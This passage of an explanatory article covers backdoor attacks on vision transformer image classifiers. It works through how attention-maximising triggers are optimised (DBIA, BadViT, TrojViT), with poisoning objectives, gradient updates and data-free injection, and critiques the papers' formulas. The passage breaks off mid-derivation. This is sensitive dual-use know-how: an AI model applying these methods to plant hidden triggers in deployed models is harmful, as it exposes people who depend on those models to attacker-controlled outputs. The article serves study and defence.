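# Backdoor triggers designed to capture a vision transformer's attention

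## What are a backdoor and an attention map?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as a sound one, but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. The trigger can be as plain as a white square in a corner. Vision transformers, a family of image models dating from 2020, make another kind of trigger possible because they compute explicit numerical weights for how much each part of an image counts. *DBIA* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used those weights to design an attention-maximising trigger, whose pixels an optimiser adjusts until the model gives the trigger as much attention as possible and the rest of the picture as little as possible.

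### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built the first image backdoors in *BadNets* (2017). In one experiment, they trained a network to find and classify American road signs. They added altered copies of stop signs to the training photographs, each with a small sticker near the bottom and the label "speed limit". They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as stickers, and with each one the trained network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

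During such training, the network receives many examples in which the sticker goes with "speed limit", and it learns from them as it does from all the others. On signs without stickers, an honestly trained network averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the backdoored ones averaged 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower). A customer who had outsourced the training, or downloaded the network from a public repository, would test it on photographs without stickers and find little wrong. In the bomb version, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a much larger drop than in the average.

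Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean photographs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger sticker. In a network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way, the sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

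### Terms and measures

Researchers usually write the act of adding a trigger to an image as

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,t$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the stamped image, and $t$ is the trigger pattern on a canvas of the same size. The mask $m$ is 1 at each pixel where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the first term vanishes and the trigger's pixel replaces the original, while all other pixels stay the same.

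A mask with values between 0 and 1 mixes the trigger into the image instead of covering part of it. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes patch-based triggers, which occupy one small region, from blended triggers, which mix a fixed pattern into the image, and dynamic triggers, which change with the input. Attention-maximising triggers are normally patch-based.

The target class is the label that the attacker wants for every stamped image. (Some attackers only want a wrong answer of any sort, and then there is no target class.) In what the literature calls a dirty-label attack, the attacker stamps training images and also changes their labels to the target class, as with the stop signs. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, so a person who inspects the data finds no mislabelled pictures. Training then minimises the sum of two errors, one on clean images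 with their true labels and one on the attacker's images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_t\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $L$ measures the error, $y$ is the true label and $y_t$ the target class.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, and it varies widely between experiments. Gu and colleagues reported success on handwritten digits with the trigger in a tenth of the training images. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), Subramanya, Saha and colleagues altered 600 images, about 0.05% of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

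Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to stay near the accuracy of an honest model. The attack success rate is the share of stamped images that the model assigns to the target class. The formal definition in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) adds a condition that is easy to overlook: it counts only images whose true class is not the target class already,

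$$\text{ASR} = P\big(\hat{y}(x') = y_t \;\big|\; y \neq y_t\big)$$

with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label. The condition matters most when there are few classes. If a test set has ten equally common classes and the count includes the target class, a perfectly honest model scores 10% without any backdoor. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same slip adds only 0.1%.

Papers define success rate and accuracy differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, divides activations by all triggered inputs, with no such exclusion. Subramanya and colleagues add the trigger to images from a single source category, so their success rate is, for instance, the share of triggered mountain bike images that the model labels as iPods. *You Are Catching My Attention*, by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, uses "clean accuracy" only for the model before the attack and "backdoor accuracy"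 for the attacked model on ordinary images, so the difference between them is the accuracy lost to the backdoor.

### A backdoor is not an adversarial patch

An older method makes a small pattern override everything else in a picture without changing the model. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a colourful sticker that pushes existing classifiers towards the label "toaster". They optimised its pixels over many images, positions, sizes and rotations to raise the average probability of that label. A network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, worked far less well.

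An adversarial patch exploits a weakness already present in a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that somebody has put there. Gu and colleagues made much the same distinction when they described adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. Someone making an adversarial patch has no influence on the model, so they must search for pixels that happen to fool it. A backdoor attacker controls some of the training or the parameters and can choose almost any pattern, even a Post-it note, because the model will learn to respond to it.

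Attention-maximising triggers combine features of both. The attacker first optimises the pattern against an unaltered model, as with a patch, and then alters the model so that the pattern leads to the target class. Yuan and colleagues optimised such a trigger for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, with "bullfrog" as the target class. The unaltered model classified 0.02% of the stamped test images as bullfrogs, and after backdoor training the figure was 100%. The trigger therefore needed the change to the model to produce the chosen label. The measurement counts only bullfrog predictions, so it doesn't show how many stamped images the unaltered model misclassified as something else.

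That possibility is real, because patches that draw attention can do serious damage without any backdoor. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) optimised adversarial patches to attract attention in unaltered vision transformers, and found that a patch covering 0.5% of the image could bring accuracy on ImageNet as low as 0%. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared a transformer, DeiT-S, with a convolutional network of similar size, ResNet-50. A convolutional network, or CNN, is an older type of image model that builds up local features with small sliding filters. DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but about 16 points less accurate once the attack had altered a single small square.

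### How a vision transformer classifies an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies the transformer, a design for text, to pictures with as few changes as possible. The model first cuts the picture into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, in patches of 16 by 16, gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns these into a vector called a token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token, because it would otherwise have no record of where in the picture the patch came from.

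An extra token, called the class token, goes in front of the 196 patch tokens and doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It starts with the same learned values for every image and collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. A small classifier then uses its final state to pick the label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch tokens instead worked about as well if they changed the learning rate, and some later designs, such as the Swin Transformer, have no class token.

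The tokens exchange information through self-attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, devised for machine translation. From each token the layer computes three vectors with three learned maps: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together determine a score, which is their dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up). The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The value is the content that a token passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

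$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V$$

The model compares every query with every key, divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, and uses a softmax to turn each token's scores into weights that add up to one. Each token then receives the weighted average of all the values. Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax to extremes where training stalls.

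The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the weights in a row always sum to one, a patch can gain attention only if other tokens lose it. If 197 tokens all had the same score, each would get about 0.5% of the attention.

Each layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own learned maps, so one may concentrate on nearby patches while another attends to the whole image. The layer joins the heads' outputs and maps them back to a single vector per token. ViT-Base, a model from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every image, each 197 by 197. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. A small pattern in a corner can therefore affect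 the class token within one layer, whereas a CNN's filters would need many layers to carry it across the image.

Attention does not overwrite the tokens. A residual connection adds the layer's input back to its output:

$$z' = \text{Attention}(z) + z$$

This description omits a normalisation step. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately and has its own residual connection. The residual connections therefore carry a token's earlier contents into the next layer, along with what attention added.

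### Who attends to whom

Token $i$ attends to token $j$ when the query of $i$ is compared with the key of $j$ and $i$ receives some of $j$'s value. The weight is $A_{ij}$, with the receiver as the row and the source as the column. Information therefore travels from $j$ to $i$, opposite to the direction of attention. A trigger that "captures attention" has large weights in its *column*, so other tokens draw on it heavily. Its row, which records what the trigger patch draws on, is of little interest.

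Papers differ in the order of the indices. Yuan and colleagues write $a_{i,j}$ for the attention score of patch $i$ "relative to" patch $j$, average it over $j$, and optimise the trigger to raise that average. Under the convention of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the average would run along a row. Each row sums to one for any image, so (leaving the class token aside) no trigger could change the average. The formula therefore makes sense only if $i$ is the patch that receives the attention. Lovisotto and colleagues also put the attended token's index first in one of their conditions, although they say clearly that many queries attend to one key.

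Measures of attention also differ in which tokens they count. Fu and colleagues measure a patch's importance by summing the attention it receives from all tokens across all heads in a layer. Other work uses only the class token's row of the attention map, because that token decides the label. A trigger could score high on one measure but not the other.

### Raw attention and attention rollout

An attention map shows these weights as a picture. The class token's map comes from its row of $A$, leaving out its weight on itself and arranging the remaining 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid over the image. Bright squares mark the patches that the class token weights most heavily. Researchers disagree about whether those patches also explain the label.

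The simplest attention map is raw attention, the matrix $A$ of one layer, taken from a single head or averaged over heads. In *DetectViT* (2026), the class token's heads attend to different regions of clean images, but when a conspicuous local trigger is present, they all attend to the small area it occupies. Faint triggers that cover the whole image affect the heads unevenly, which averaging over heads would obscure.

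The trouble with raw attention comes in deep layers. By then the token that began as patch 50 has absorbed material from many other patches, so a large weight on it no longer means that the model is drawing on that part of the picture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Start with $\bar{A}_\ell$, the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ averaged over heads. Because of the residual connection, each token keeps its own content as well as receiving from others, and rollout represents this by mixing in the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

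$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,\bar{A}_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

Then multiply the matrices of successive layers together:

$$R_\ell = \hat{A}_\ell\, R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_1 = \hat{A}_1$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $R_\ell$ estimates how much of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ comes from input token $j$. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route from input token $j$ to token $i$, then adds up the results for all routes.

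Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens, a class token and a patch. In both layers, the class token gives weight 0.6 to the patch and 0.4 to itself, and the patch attends only to itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, the class token's weights are 0.3 on the patch and 0.7 on itself. Information from the patch can move to the class token in the first layer and stay there (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), or stay in the patch and move in the second layer (1 × 0.3 = 0.30). Rollout adds these and attributes 0.51 of the class token to the patch, whereas the raw attention weight in the last layer is 0.6.

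Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the input words one at a time, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking of the words with their ranking by attention. In the last layer, the rank correlation averaged 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, raw attention did better, at 0.69 against 0.32. On a larger language model trained to judge sentiment, they compared both methods with the model's gradients instead, and both correlated only weakly in the last layer, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The evidence for rollout is therefore good in the deep layers of one small text model but weak elsewhere. Dosovitskiy and colleagues nevertheless used rollout for the attention maps in their vision transformer paper, and Lv and colleagues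 adopted it for their triggers.

Lv and colleagues write rollout with $A + I$, without the halving. Their matrix is exactly twice the standard one at every layer, so over 12 layers the entries become 4,096 times as large. The relative pattern is the same, but the entries are no longer shares of a whole. Lv and colleagues use rollout for models with a class token and raw attention for the Swin Transformer.

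Every version of rollout is an approximation. It treats all heads as equally important, gives the residual connection a fixed half of the weight, and ignores both the feed-forward networks and the content of the values. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for exactly how the model's internal states evolve. A rollout map also does not depend on the label, because it estimates what reaches the class token regardless of which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out.

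### Grad-CAM

A CNN usually has no attention weights to read, so researchers who want a comparable picture turn to gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps $F^k$ of a late convolutional layer, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned feature is present. For a chosen class $c$ they compute how sensitively the class score responds to each feature map, and average that gradient over the grid to get one weight per map, $\alpha_k^c$. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

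$$\text{Grad-CAM}^c = \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, F^k\Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map of a CNN shows what raises the score of one class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat. A plain rollout map of a transformer may look similar, but it shows where the class token's content came from. Subramanya and colleagues wanted class-specific maps for vision transformers, so they multiplied the attention weights by the gradients of the class score before rolling them out.

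## How is a trigger optimised to capture attention?

An attacker with a copy of a vision transformer can calculate how a small change in any pixel would alter the attention map. To optimise a trigger, the attacker repeats this calculation many times, each time adjusting the trigger's pixels slightly to draw more attention to them. Published methods differ in how they score attention, where they place the trigger and whether the optimisation uses the target class.

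### An ideal attention map

Lv and colleagues first choose where the trigger will sit, and keep that mask $m$ unchanged. They then define an ideal attention map, with the value 1 on the trigger and 0 on the background, and look for the pattern $t$ that brings the model's real map as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{t}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert a(x'_n) - a^{*} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $a(x'_n)$ is the model's attention map for the $n$-th image with the trigger $t$ stamped on it, and $a^{*}$ is the ideal map. The formula sums the squared difference between the two maps over all positions and all $N$ images. Dividing by $N$ would give an average per image without changing which trigger pattern is best.

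Because the sum runs over many images, a single pattern has to work on all of them. A pattern fitted to one photograph could exploit details specific to that photograph. Over many images, the effects of such details tend to cancel, leaving the pixel changes that help on most images. Lv and colleagues used 2,000 images. To attack models trained on ImageNet, they took them from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and enlarged them to the models' input size.

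The formula contains no labels, so it would give the same trigger whether the attacker later chose "matchstick" or "bullfrog" as the target class. Lv and colleagues bring in the target class only when they plant the backdoor. Attention rollout suits this kind of objective because it gives one map per image, whereas Grad-CAM gives one per class.

The trigger was a square of 48 by 48 pixels, 4.59% of the image, which covers nine patches when it lines up with the grid. No trigger of this size can match the ideal map exactly, because that would require all nine patches to have weight 1. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* notes that the rows of a properly normalised rollout matrix sum to one, like those of the attention matrices. If the class token divides its attention equally among the nine patches, the loss for that image is about 7.1, compared with 8.0 when one of the nine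 gets all the attention and 8.9 when all 196 patches get equal attention. The squared loss therefore favours a trigger that holds attention across its whole area.

Rescaling the map would remove the obstacle. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which fine-tuned a vision transformer to attend to images more as people do, rescaled each rollout map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. Lv and colleagues report no such step. Their version of rollout also leaves out the halving, so the scale on which they compared the two maps can't be determined from the formulas alone.

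Rescaling the attention maps affects which triggers score well. Suppose four patches have attention weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, and the first carries the trigger. After rescaling, the weights become 1, 0, 0 and 0, which match the ideal exactly even though the trigger has only 28% of the attention. A low loss on rescaled maps therefore shows that the trigger stands out from the background, but not that it has most of the attention.

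### From the map back to the pixels

In each round of the optimisation, Lv and colleagues stamp the current trigger on the images, run them through the model and compare the attention maps with the ideal. They then work backwards with the chain rule. The loss depends on the map, the map on the attention weights, the weights on the queries and keys, and the queries and keys on the pixels. Multiplying the sensitivities along this chain gives the gradient, which records for each pixel how fast the loss would change if that pixel changed. The update is

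$$t \;\leftarrow\; t - \eta\, m\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial t}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying by the mask $m$ discards the gradient everywhere outside the trigger, so the background never changes.

Gradients can pass through rollout because it only averages, adds and multiplies matrices. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* also passed gradients through rollout, but used them to update the model's parameters and left the images unchanged.

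Trigger optimisation keeps the model's parameters fixed, so accuracy on clean images cannot change at this stage. If the parameters could change too, the optimiser might lower the loss by training the model to attend to one corner of every image, which would harm its performance on clean images. With the parameters frozen, the optimiser can lower the loss only by finding a pattern that this particular model already attends to. Lv and colleagues later alter the model, but only in layers after the last attention step, so the trigger still receives the same attention.

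A small region can attract attention from nearly every token in the image, which Lovisotto and colleagues explain through the geometry of queries and keys. In a trained transformer, the queries in an attention head often lie close together, and so do the keys, but the two clusters are far apart. If the optimiser moves a patch's key towards the cluster of queries, the patch gets a high score with almost all of them, so the optimiser doesn't have to target each token separately.

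In a simulation from a study of adversarial patches, the attacker could change only one token and had to make at least 95% of the queries place at least 99% of their attention on it. The necessary change was smaller when the vectors had more entries, when the inputs lay further from zero on average, and when the query and key maps had larger weights. Training appears to produce these large weights. In the first layer, the combined query and key maps could multiply a vector's length by at most 0.80 in a randomly initialised model, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. These findings apply equally to a backdoor trigger optimised before anyone has altered the model.

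### An example with four patches

Suppose that the class token divides its attention among four patches, and the first patch carries the trigger. At the start all four have the same score. The softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, and the squared loss is

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

Suppose the optimiser now changes the trigger's pixels so that the trigger's score is 4 higher than each of the others. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, the trigger's weight becomes $54.6/(54.6+3)$, or about 0.948, and each of the other weights falls to about 0.017. The loss falls to about 0.004. The attention ratio, which is the trigger's attention divided by the background's, rises from 0.33 to $0.948/0.052$, or about 18.

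That figure compares the trigger with the whole background. A comparison with the average background patch would give about 55. Lv and colleagues define their ratio only as the attention of the trigger to the attention of the background, and report 7.20 for ViT, 15.16 for DeiT and 1.38 for Swin on the ImageNet models. If these ratios compare total attention, the triggers hold about 88%, 94% and 58% of it. If they compare attention per unit area, the shares are only about 26%, 42% and 6%. The Swin trigger covers 4.59% of the picture, so it might hold most of the attention or barely more than it would if attention were uniform. Lv and colleagues give these ratios for the CIFAR-10 images on which they optimised the triggers, so the ratios don't show how much attention the triggers draw on ImageNet photographs.

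### Why progress slows

Write $p$ for the trigger's weight and $s$ for its lead in score over the other three patches. The three share the remaining $1-p$ equally, so the loss is $\tfrac{4}{3}(1-p)^2$. When the score rises slightly, the softmax raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, and the loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{ds} = \tfrac{8}{3}\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

When the scores are equal, raising the trigger's score by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.038. Once the trigger leads by 4, the same increase lowers the loss by only 0.0006, because the softmax has saturated and its weights are so near 0 or 1 that changes in the scores hardly move them. The table also gives the rate for a logarithmic loss, $-\log p$, which falls at the rate $1-p$.

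| Trigger's lead in score | Attention on trigger | Squared loss | Rate of fall, squared loss | Rate of fall, logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.006 | 1.317 | 0.016 | 0.994 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.111 | 0.158 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Slow progress at the bottom of the table does little harm, because the trigger already has nearly all the attention. It is a bigger problem in the top row, where the trigger starts well behind the other patches and has almost no attention. The loss is highest there, but the squared loss has a very small gradient. The logarithmic loss is steepest in that row.

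Lovisotto and colleagues looked for the same problem in real models. They split the gradient through an attention layer into a part that passes through the attention weights and a part that passes through the values. In ViT and DeiT models, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack that only tries to cause a wrong answer will therefore mostly change what a patch passes on rather than how much attention it gets. To correct this, they used a loss on the attention scores before the softmax. In the four-patch example, such a loss would fall at the same rate in every row of the table.

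The remedy worked well for adversarial patches. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a patch optimised only to cause errors lowered ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%. Adding a loss on the class token's scores lowered it to 0.1%. With the loss of Fu et al., which measures attention after the softmax, accuracy was 17.5%. The backdoor methods of Lv et al., Yuan et al. and Zheng et al. also measure attention after the softmax, so they have the same saturation problem, though it is less severe where they take a logarithm.

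### One patch in every layer

Yuan and colleagues, in a method they call BadViT, shrink the trigger to a single patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. For each layer they compute the average attention score of that patch, and they look for the pixels that make the sum over all layers as large as possible:

$$\max_{t}\; \sum_{l} \bar{a}^{\,l}_{k}(x')$$

where $k$ is the position of the trigger patch and $\bar{a}^{\,l}_{k}$ its average score in layer $l$. In practice they optimise a logarithmic version, starting from random noise and using images from the model's own training set. The target class has no place in the formula.

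The logarithmic loss, as printed, applies a negative log-likelihood to values that already have a minus sign in front of the logarithm. Under the usual definition the two signs cancel, and the update would drive attention away from the trigger. The stated aim and the published attention maps both show that Yuan and colleagues meant to draw attention towards the trigger, so the intended loss is presumably $-\sum_l \log \bar{a}^{\,l}_{k}$.

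Lv and colleagues take their map from the last block of the model because they found that it usually gave better attention. For ViT and DeiT, rollout to the last block multiplies the attention matrices of all the earlier ones, so their objective, like that of Yuan and colleagues, uses every layer. But the two objectives weight the layers very differently. Suppose a trigger patch receives all the attention in one layer of a 12-layer model, and in the other 11 layers every token attends equally to all 197 tokens. If the capture happens in the first layer, rollout gives the trigger a weight of about 0.50 in the class token's final state. If it happens in the last layer, the weight is only about 0.005, because the token at the trigger's position has by then become a mixture of the whole image. In the sum that Yuan and colleagues use, the capture adds the same amount in either layer.

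For the Swin Transformer, Lv and colleagues use raw attention from the last block, so a high weight may belong to a token that already contains information from much of the background.

### Adding the target class

In *TrojViT*, Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022) split the trigger into pieces and place each piece on a patch that matters for the target class. They measure how sensitive the model's error on that class is to each pixel, add up the absolute sensitivities in each patch, and select the patches with the highest totals. The selected patches don't have to touch. The trigger covers one to nine patches, or 0.51% to 4.59% of the image, and its pixel values are added to the underlying image instead of replacing it.

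The next step is to optimise the pixels with a loss in two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x', y_t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l} \log \sum_{h}\sum_{i} A^{l,h}_{i \to T}$$

The first term is the model's error when the desired answer is the target class $y_t$. In the second, $T$ is the set of trigger patches, and $A^{l,h}_{i \to T}$ is the attention from token $i$ to those patches in head $h$ of layer $l$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Because the logarithm applies to the total attention over all the trigger patches, this loss does not depend on how that total is divided among them, unlike the squared loss of Lv and colleagues.

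The target-class term has an effect even before anyone plants a backdoor. On an unaltered DeiT-S, Zheng and colleagues found that their trigger already produced the target class on 31.23% of images, compared with 0.08% for a trigger made with Lv and colleagues' method. Zheng and colleagues' trigger is partly a targeted adversarial patch, while the other draws attention without favouring the target class.

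A loss with two parts can pull the pixels in two directions, and simply adding the parts can go badly wrong. Fu and colleagues measured this with adversarial patches on DeiT-Base. A patch that they optimised only to cause errors lowered accuracy to 22.12%. When they added an attention loss directly, the attack became much weaker and accuracy was 63.46%. When they corrected for conflicts between the two gradients, accuracy fell to 18.95%. (Conflicts of this kind may also have contributed to the poor result that Lovisotto and colleagues got with the same loss, so saturation is not necessarily the whole reason for it.)

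Zheng and colleagues use essentially the same correction, known as gradient surgery. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the classification part and $g_a$ that of the attention part. If the two point in broadly similar directions, meaning that their dot product is positive, the method adds them. Otherwise it first removes from $g_a$ the component that works against $g_c$:

$$g = g_c + g_a - \frac{g_c \cdot g_a}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c$$

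Suppose a trigger has only two adjustable pixels, the target-class gradient is $g_c = (1, 0)$, and the attention gradient is $g_a = (-1, 2)$. Adding them gives $(0, 2)$. A small step in that direction improves attention but not the target-class objective, because the gradients cancel in the first pixel. The dot product of the two gradients is −1, so the correction adds $(1, 0)$ to the sum. The result is $(1, 2)$, and a small step in this direction improves both objectives.

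The correction protects progress on the target class, but the attention loss can still get worse. For example, when $g_a = (-2, 1)$ and the corrected gradient is $(1, 1)$, a small descent step using the corrected gradient raises the attention loss. Optimising an attention-maximising trigger this way therefore sacrifices some attention whenever the target class requires it.

| | Lv and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
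|---|---|---|---|
| Attention measured in | Last block, by rollout (ViT, DeiT) or raw attention (Swin) | Every layer | Every layer |
| Trigger area | 4.59% | Usually 0.51% | 0.51% to 4.59% |
| Placement | One square, fixed in advance | One patch, fixed in advance | Patches to which the target-class error is most sensitive |
| Target class in the objective | No | No | Yes |

### Attention received or attention given

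All three objectives make sense only if they measure the attention from other tokens to the trigger, because the attention from the trigger's own token has a fixed total. Some of the papers are clearer than others about which of the two they measure.

Lv and colleagues describe their map as the attention flowing from the image to the chosen layer. For models with a class token, this is the attention each patch receives from the class token. Swin's attention matrix has a row for every token, and their formulas do not specify how they turn it into a single map. Yuan and colleagues' formula must also average over the tokens that attend to the trigger, despite the order of its indices.

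The arrow from $i$ to $T$ in Zheng and colleagues' loss clearly shows the direction of attention, but their worked example is inconsistent. It defines $S_i^j$ as the attention of patch $i$ to patch $j$, then says that the method increases $S_3^j$ for all three values of $j$, where patch 3 carries the trigger. By that definition, these are the weights patch 3 gives to the patches, which can't all increase. The loss and the statement that the trigger patch should gain attention both indicate that the method increases the attention patch 3 receives.

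### Using attention to decide where a trigger goes

A backdoor attack can also use a model's attention without trying to attract it. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, use an attention map to set the trigger's shape and location. They select the pixels with the highest weights because they reason that these influence the classification most. The map determines the mask $m$, and a separate procedure produces the pattern $t$. This places the trigger where the model's attention is already high, instead of drawing attention to a new location as an attention-maximising trigger does.

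Yuan and colleagues normally put the trigger in the top left corner because that patch usually does not have the highest attention in the original image. If the trigger captures attention there, the effect comes from its pattern and not its position. Zheng and colleagues choose the position by ranking patches by the gradient of the target-class error rather than by attention.

Fu and colleagues, again using adversarial patches, tested placement separately from the pattern by leaving out the attention loss. They attacked the patch that received the most attention in the fifth layer. They avoided later layers because the tokens there already mix information from many patches, and choosing the patch by its attention in early layers generally gave stronger attacks.

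A randomly placed patch apparently lowers a transformer's accuracy almost as much as one placed using attention. When one patch was altered, accuracy on DeiT-S was 6.25% with attention-based placement and 7.41% with random placement. On DeiT-Base, the figures were 22.12% and 24.76%. For ResNet-50, which has no attention weights, placing the patch by the size of the pixel gradients lowered accuracy to 24.00%, from 31.57% with random placement.

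Backdoor triggers may be more sensitive to position. Zheng and colleagues report success rates of 89.6% and 94.7% for two square triggers in different places on the image, and 99.9% for a trigger split into separate pieces. The split trigger differs from the squares in more than location, so the three figures do not measure the effect of placement alone.

### Eroding the image where attention is sensitive

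Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, use attention in a third way. Their trigger has no fixed pattern or location. For each image, they calculate how much the model's error would change with small changes in the last layer's attention, and select the areas where this gradient is largest. These are not necessarily the areas with the most attention, because slightly changing the weight of a patch with high attention may have little effect on the error.

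Guo and colleagues then apply erosion to the selected pixels. This standard image-processing operation replaces a pixel's value in each colour channel with the lowest value among its neighbours, so dark areas grow slightly and bright ones shrink. They blend the result with the original picture and add a small constant signal. The changes are faint and scattered over the image, and the model learns to associate them with the target class from mislabelled training examples. No step is designed to raise the attention on the altered pixels.

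Guo and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the attention gradient selects better pixels than chance. They compared the two on DeiT-S with ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. With erosion alone, the attack success rate was 70.29% for pixels chosen by gradient and 78.01% for random ones. Adding the constant signal raised these figures to 89.26% and 91.57%, a much larger difference than the choice of pixels made. The gradient did better only when blending was added as well, at 94.78% against 90.49%. Guo and colleagues nevertheless write that erosion at high attention gradients significantly outperforms random selection.

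## Why would capturing attention reduce interference?

An attention-maximising trigger is supposed to prevent two kinds of interference. The rest of the image can pull the model back towards the true label when the attacker uses the backdoor, which lowers the attack success rate. Planting the backdoor can also change how the model treats ordinary images, which lowers clean accuracy. Lv and colleagues expected a trigger that captures attention to help with both. This matters more for their attack, DBIA, than for most others because its training images are unrelated to the model's task.

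### Training on the wrong images

DBIA's attacker has a complete copy of the model but none of the images it learned from, as could happen with a model trained on private medical records. Without that data, the attacker has to drop the half of ordinary backdoor training that uses clean images with their true labels. Lv and colleagues took a stand-in dataset of unrelated images, stamped the trigger on every one and gave them all the same label. For the ImageNet models, the label on the CIFAR-10 images was "matchstick". For the CIFAR-10 models, the images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and the label was "truck". (They kept only CIFAR-100 images that belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes.)

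A model can score perfectly on such a dataset without learning anything about the trigger, because it only has to answer "matchstick" every time. The final layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score, and a large enough bias for "matchstick" would produce that answer for any picture.

Lv and colleagues warned of this danger in 2021, and a later experiment from the same group confirmed it. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) used photographs of celebrities' faces as stand-in images to plant backdoors in a ViT and a VGG16 with the method from *BadNets*. The attack success rates were 99.95% and 100%, but both models' accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, which is what a model would score if it gave every picture in ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same label.

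An older method, Trojaning Attack, replaces the missing data by synthesising an image for every class, so that the model can still be trained on its original task. This is slow with 1,000 classes. Lv and colleagues estimated that it would take 83,247 seconds (about 23 hours) on DeiT, compared with 166 seconds for DBIA.

### From attention to a constant signal

DBIA's answer is to make the trigger the only thing in the picture that the model attends to, and therefore the only thing it learns from. The reasoning starts with the weighted average that every attention layer computes. Let $p$ be the class token's attention to the trigger and $v_T$ the trigger's value vector, and let $w_j$ and $v_j$ be the weights and values of the background patches. The output is

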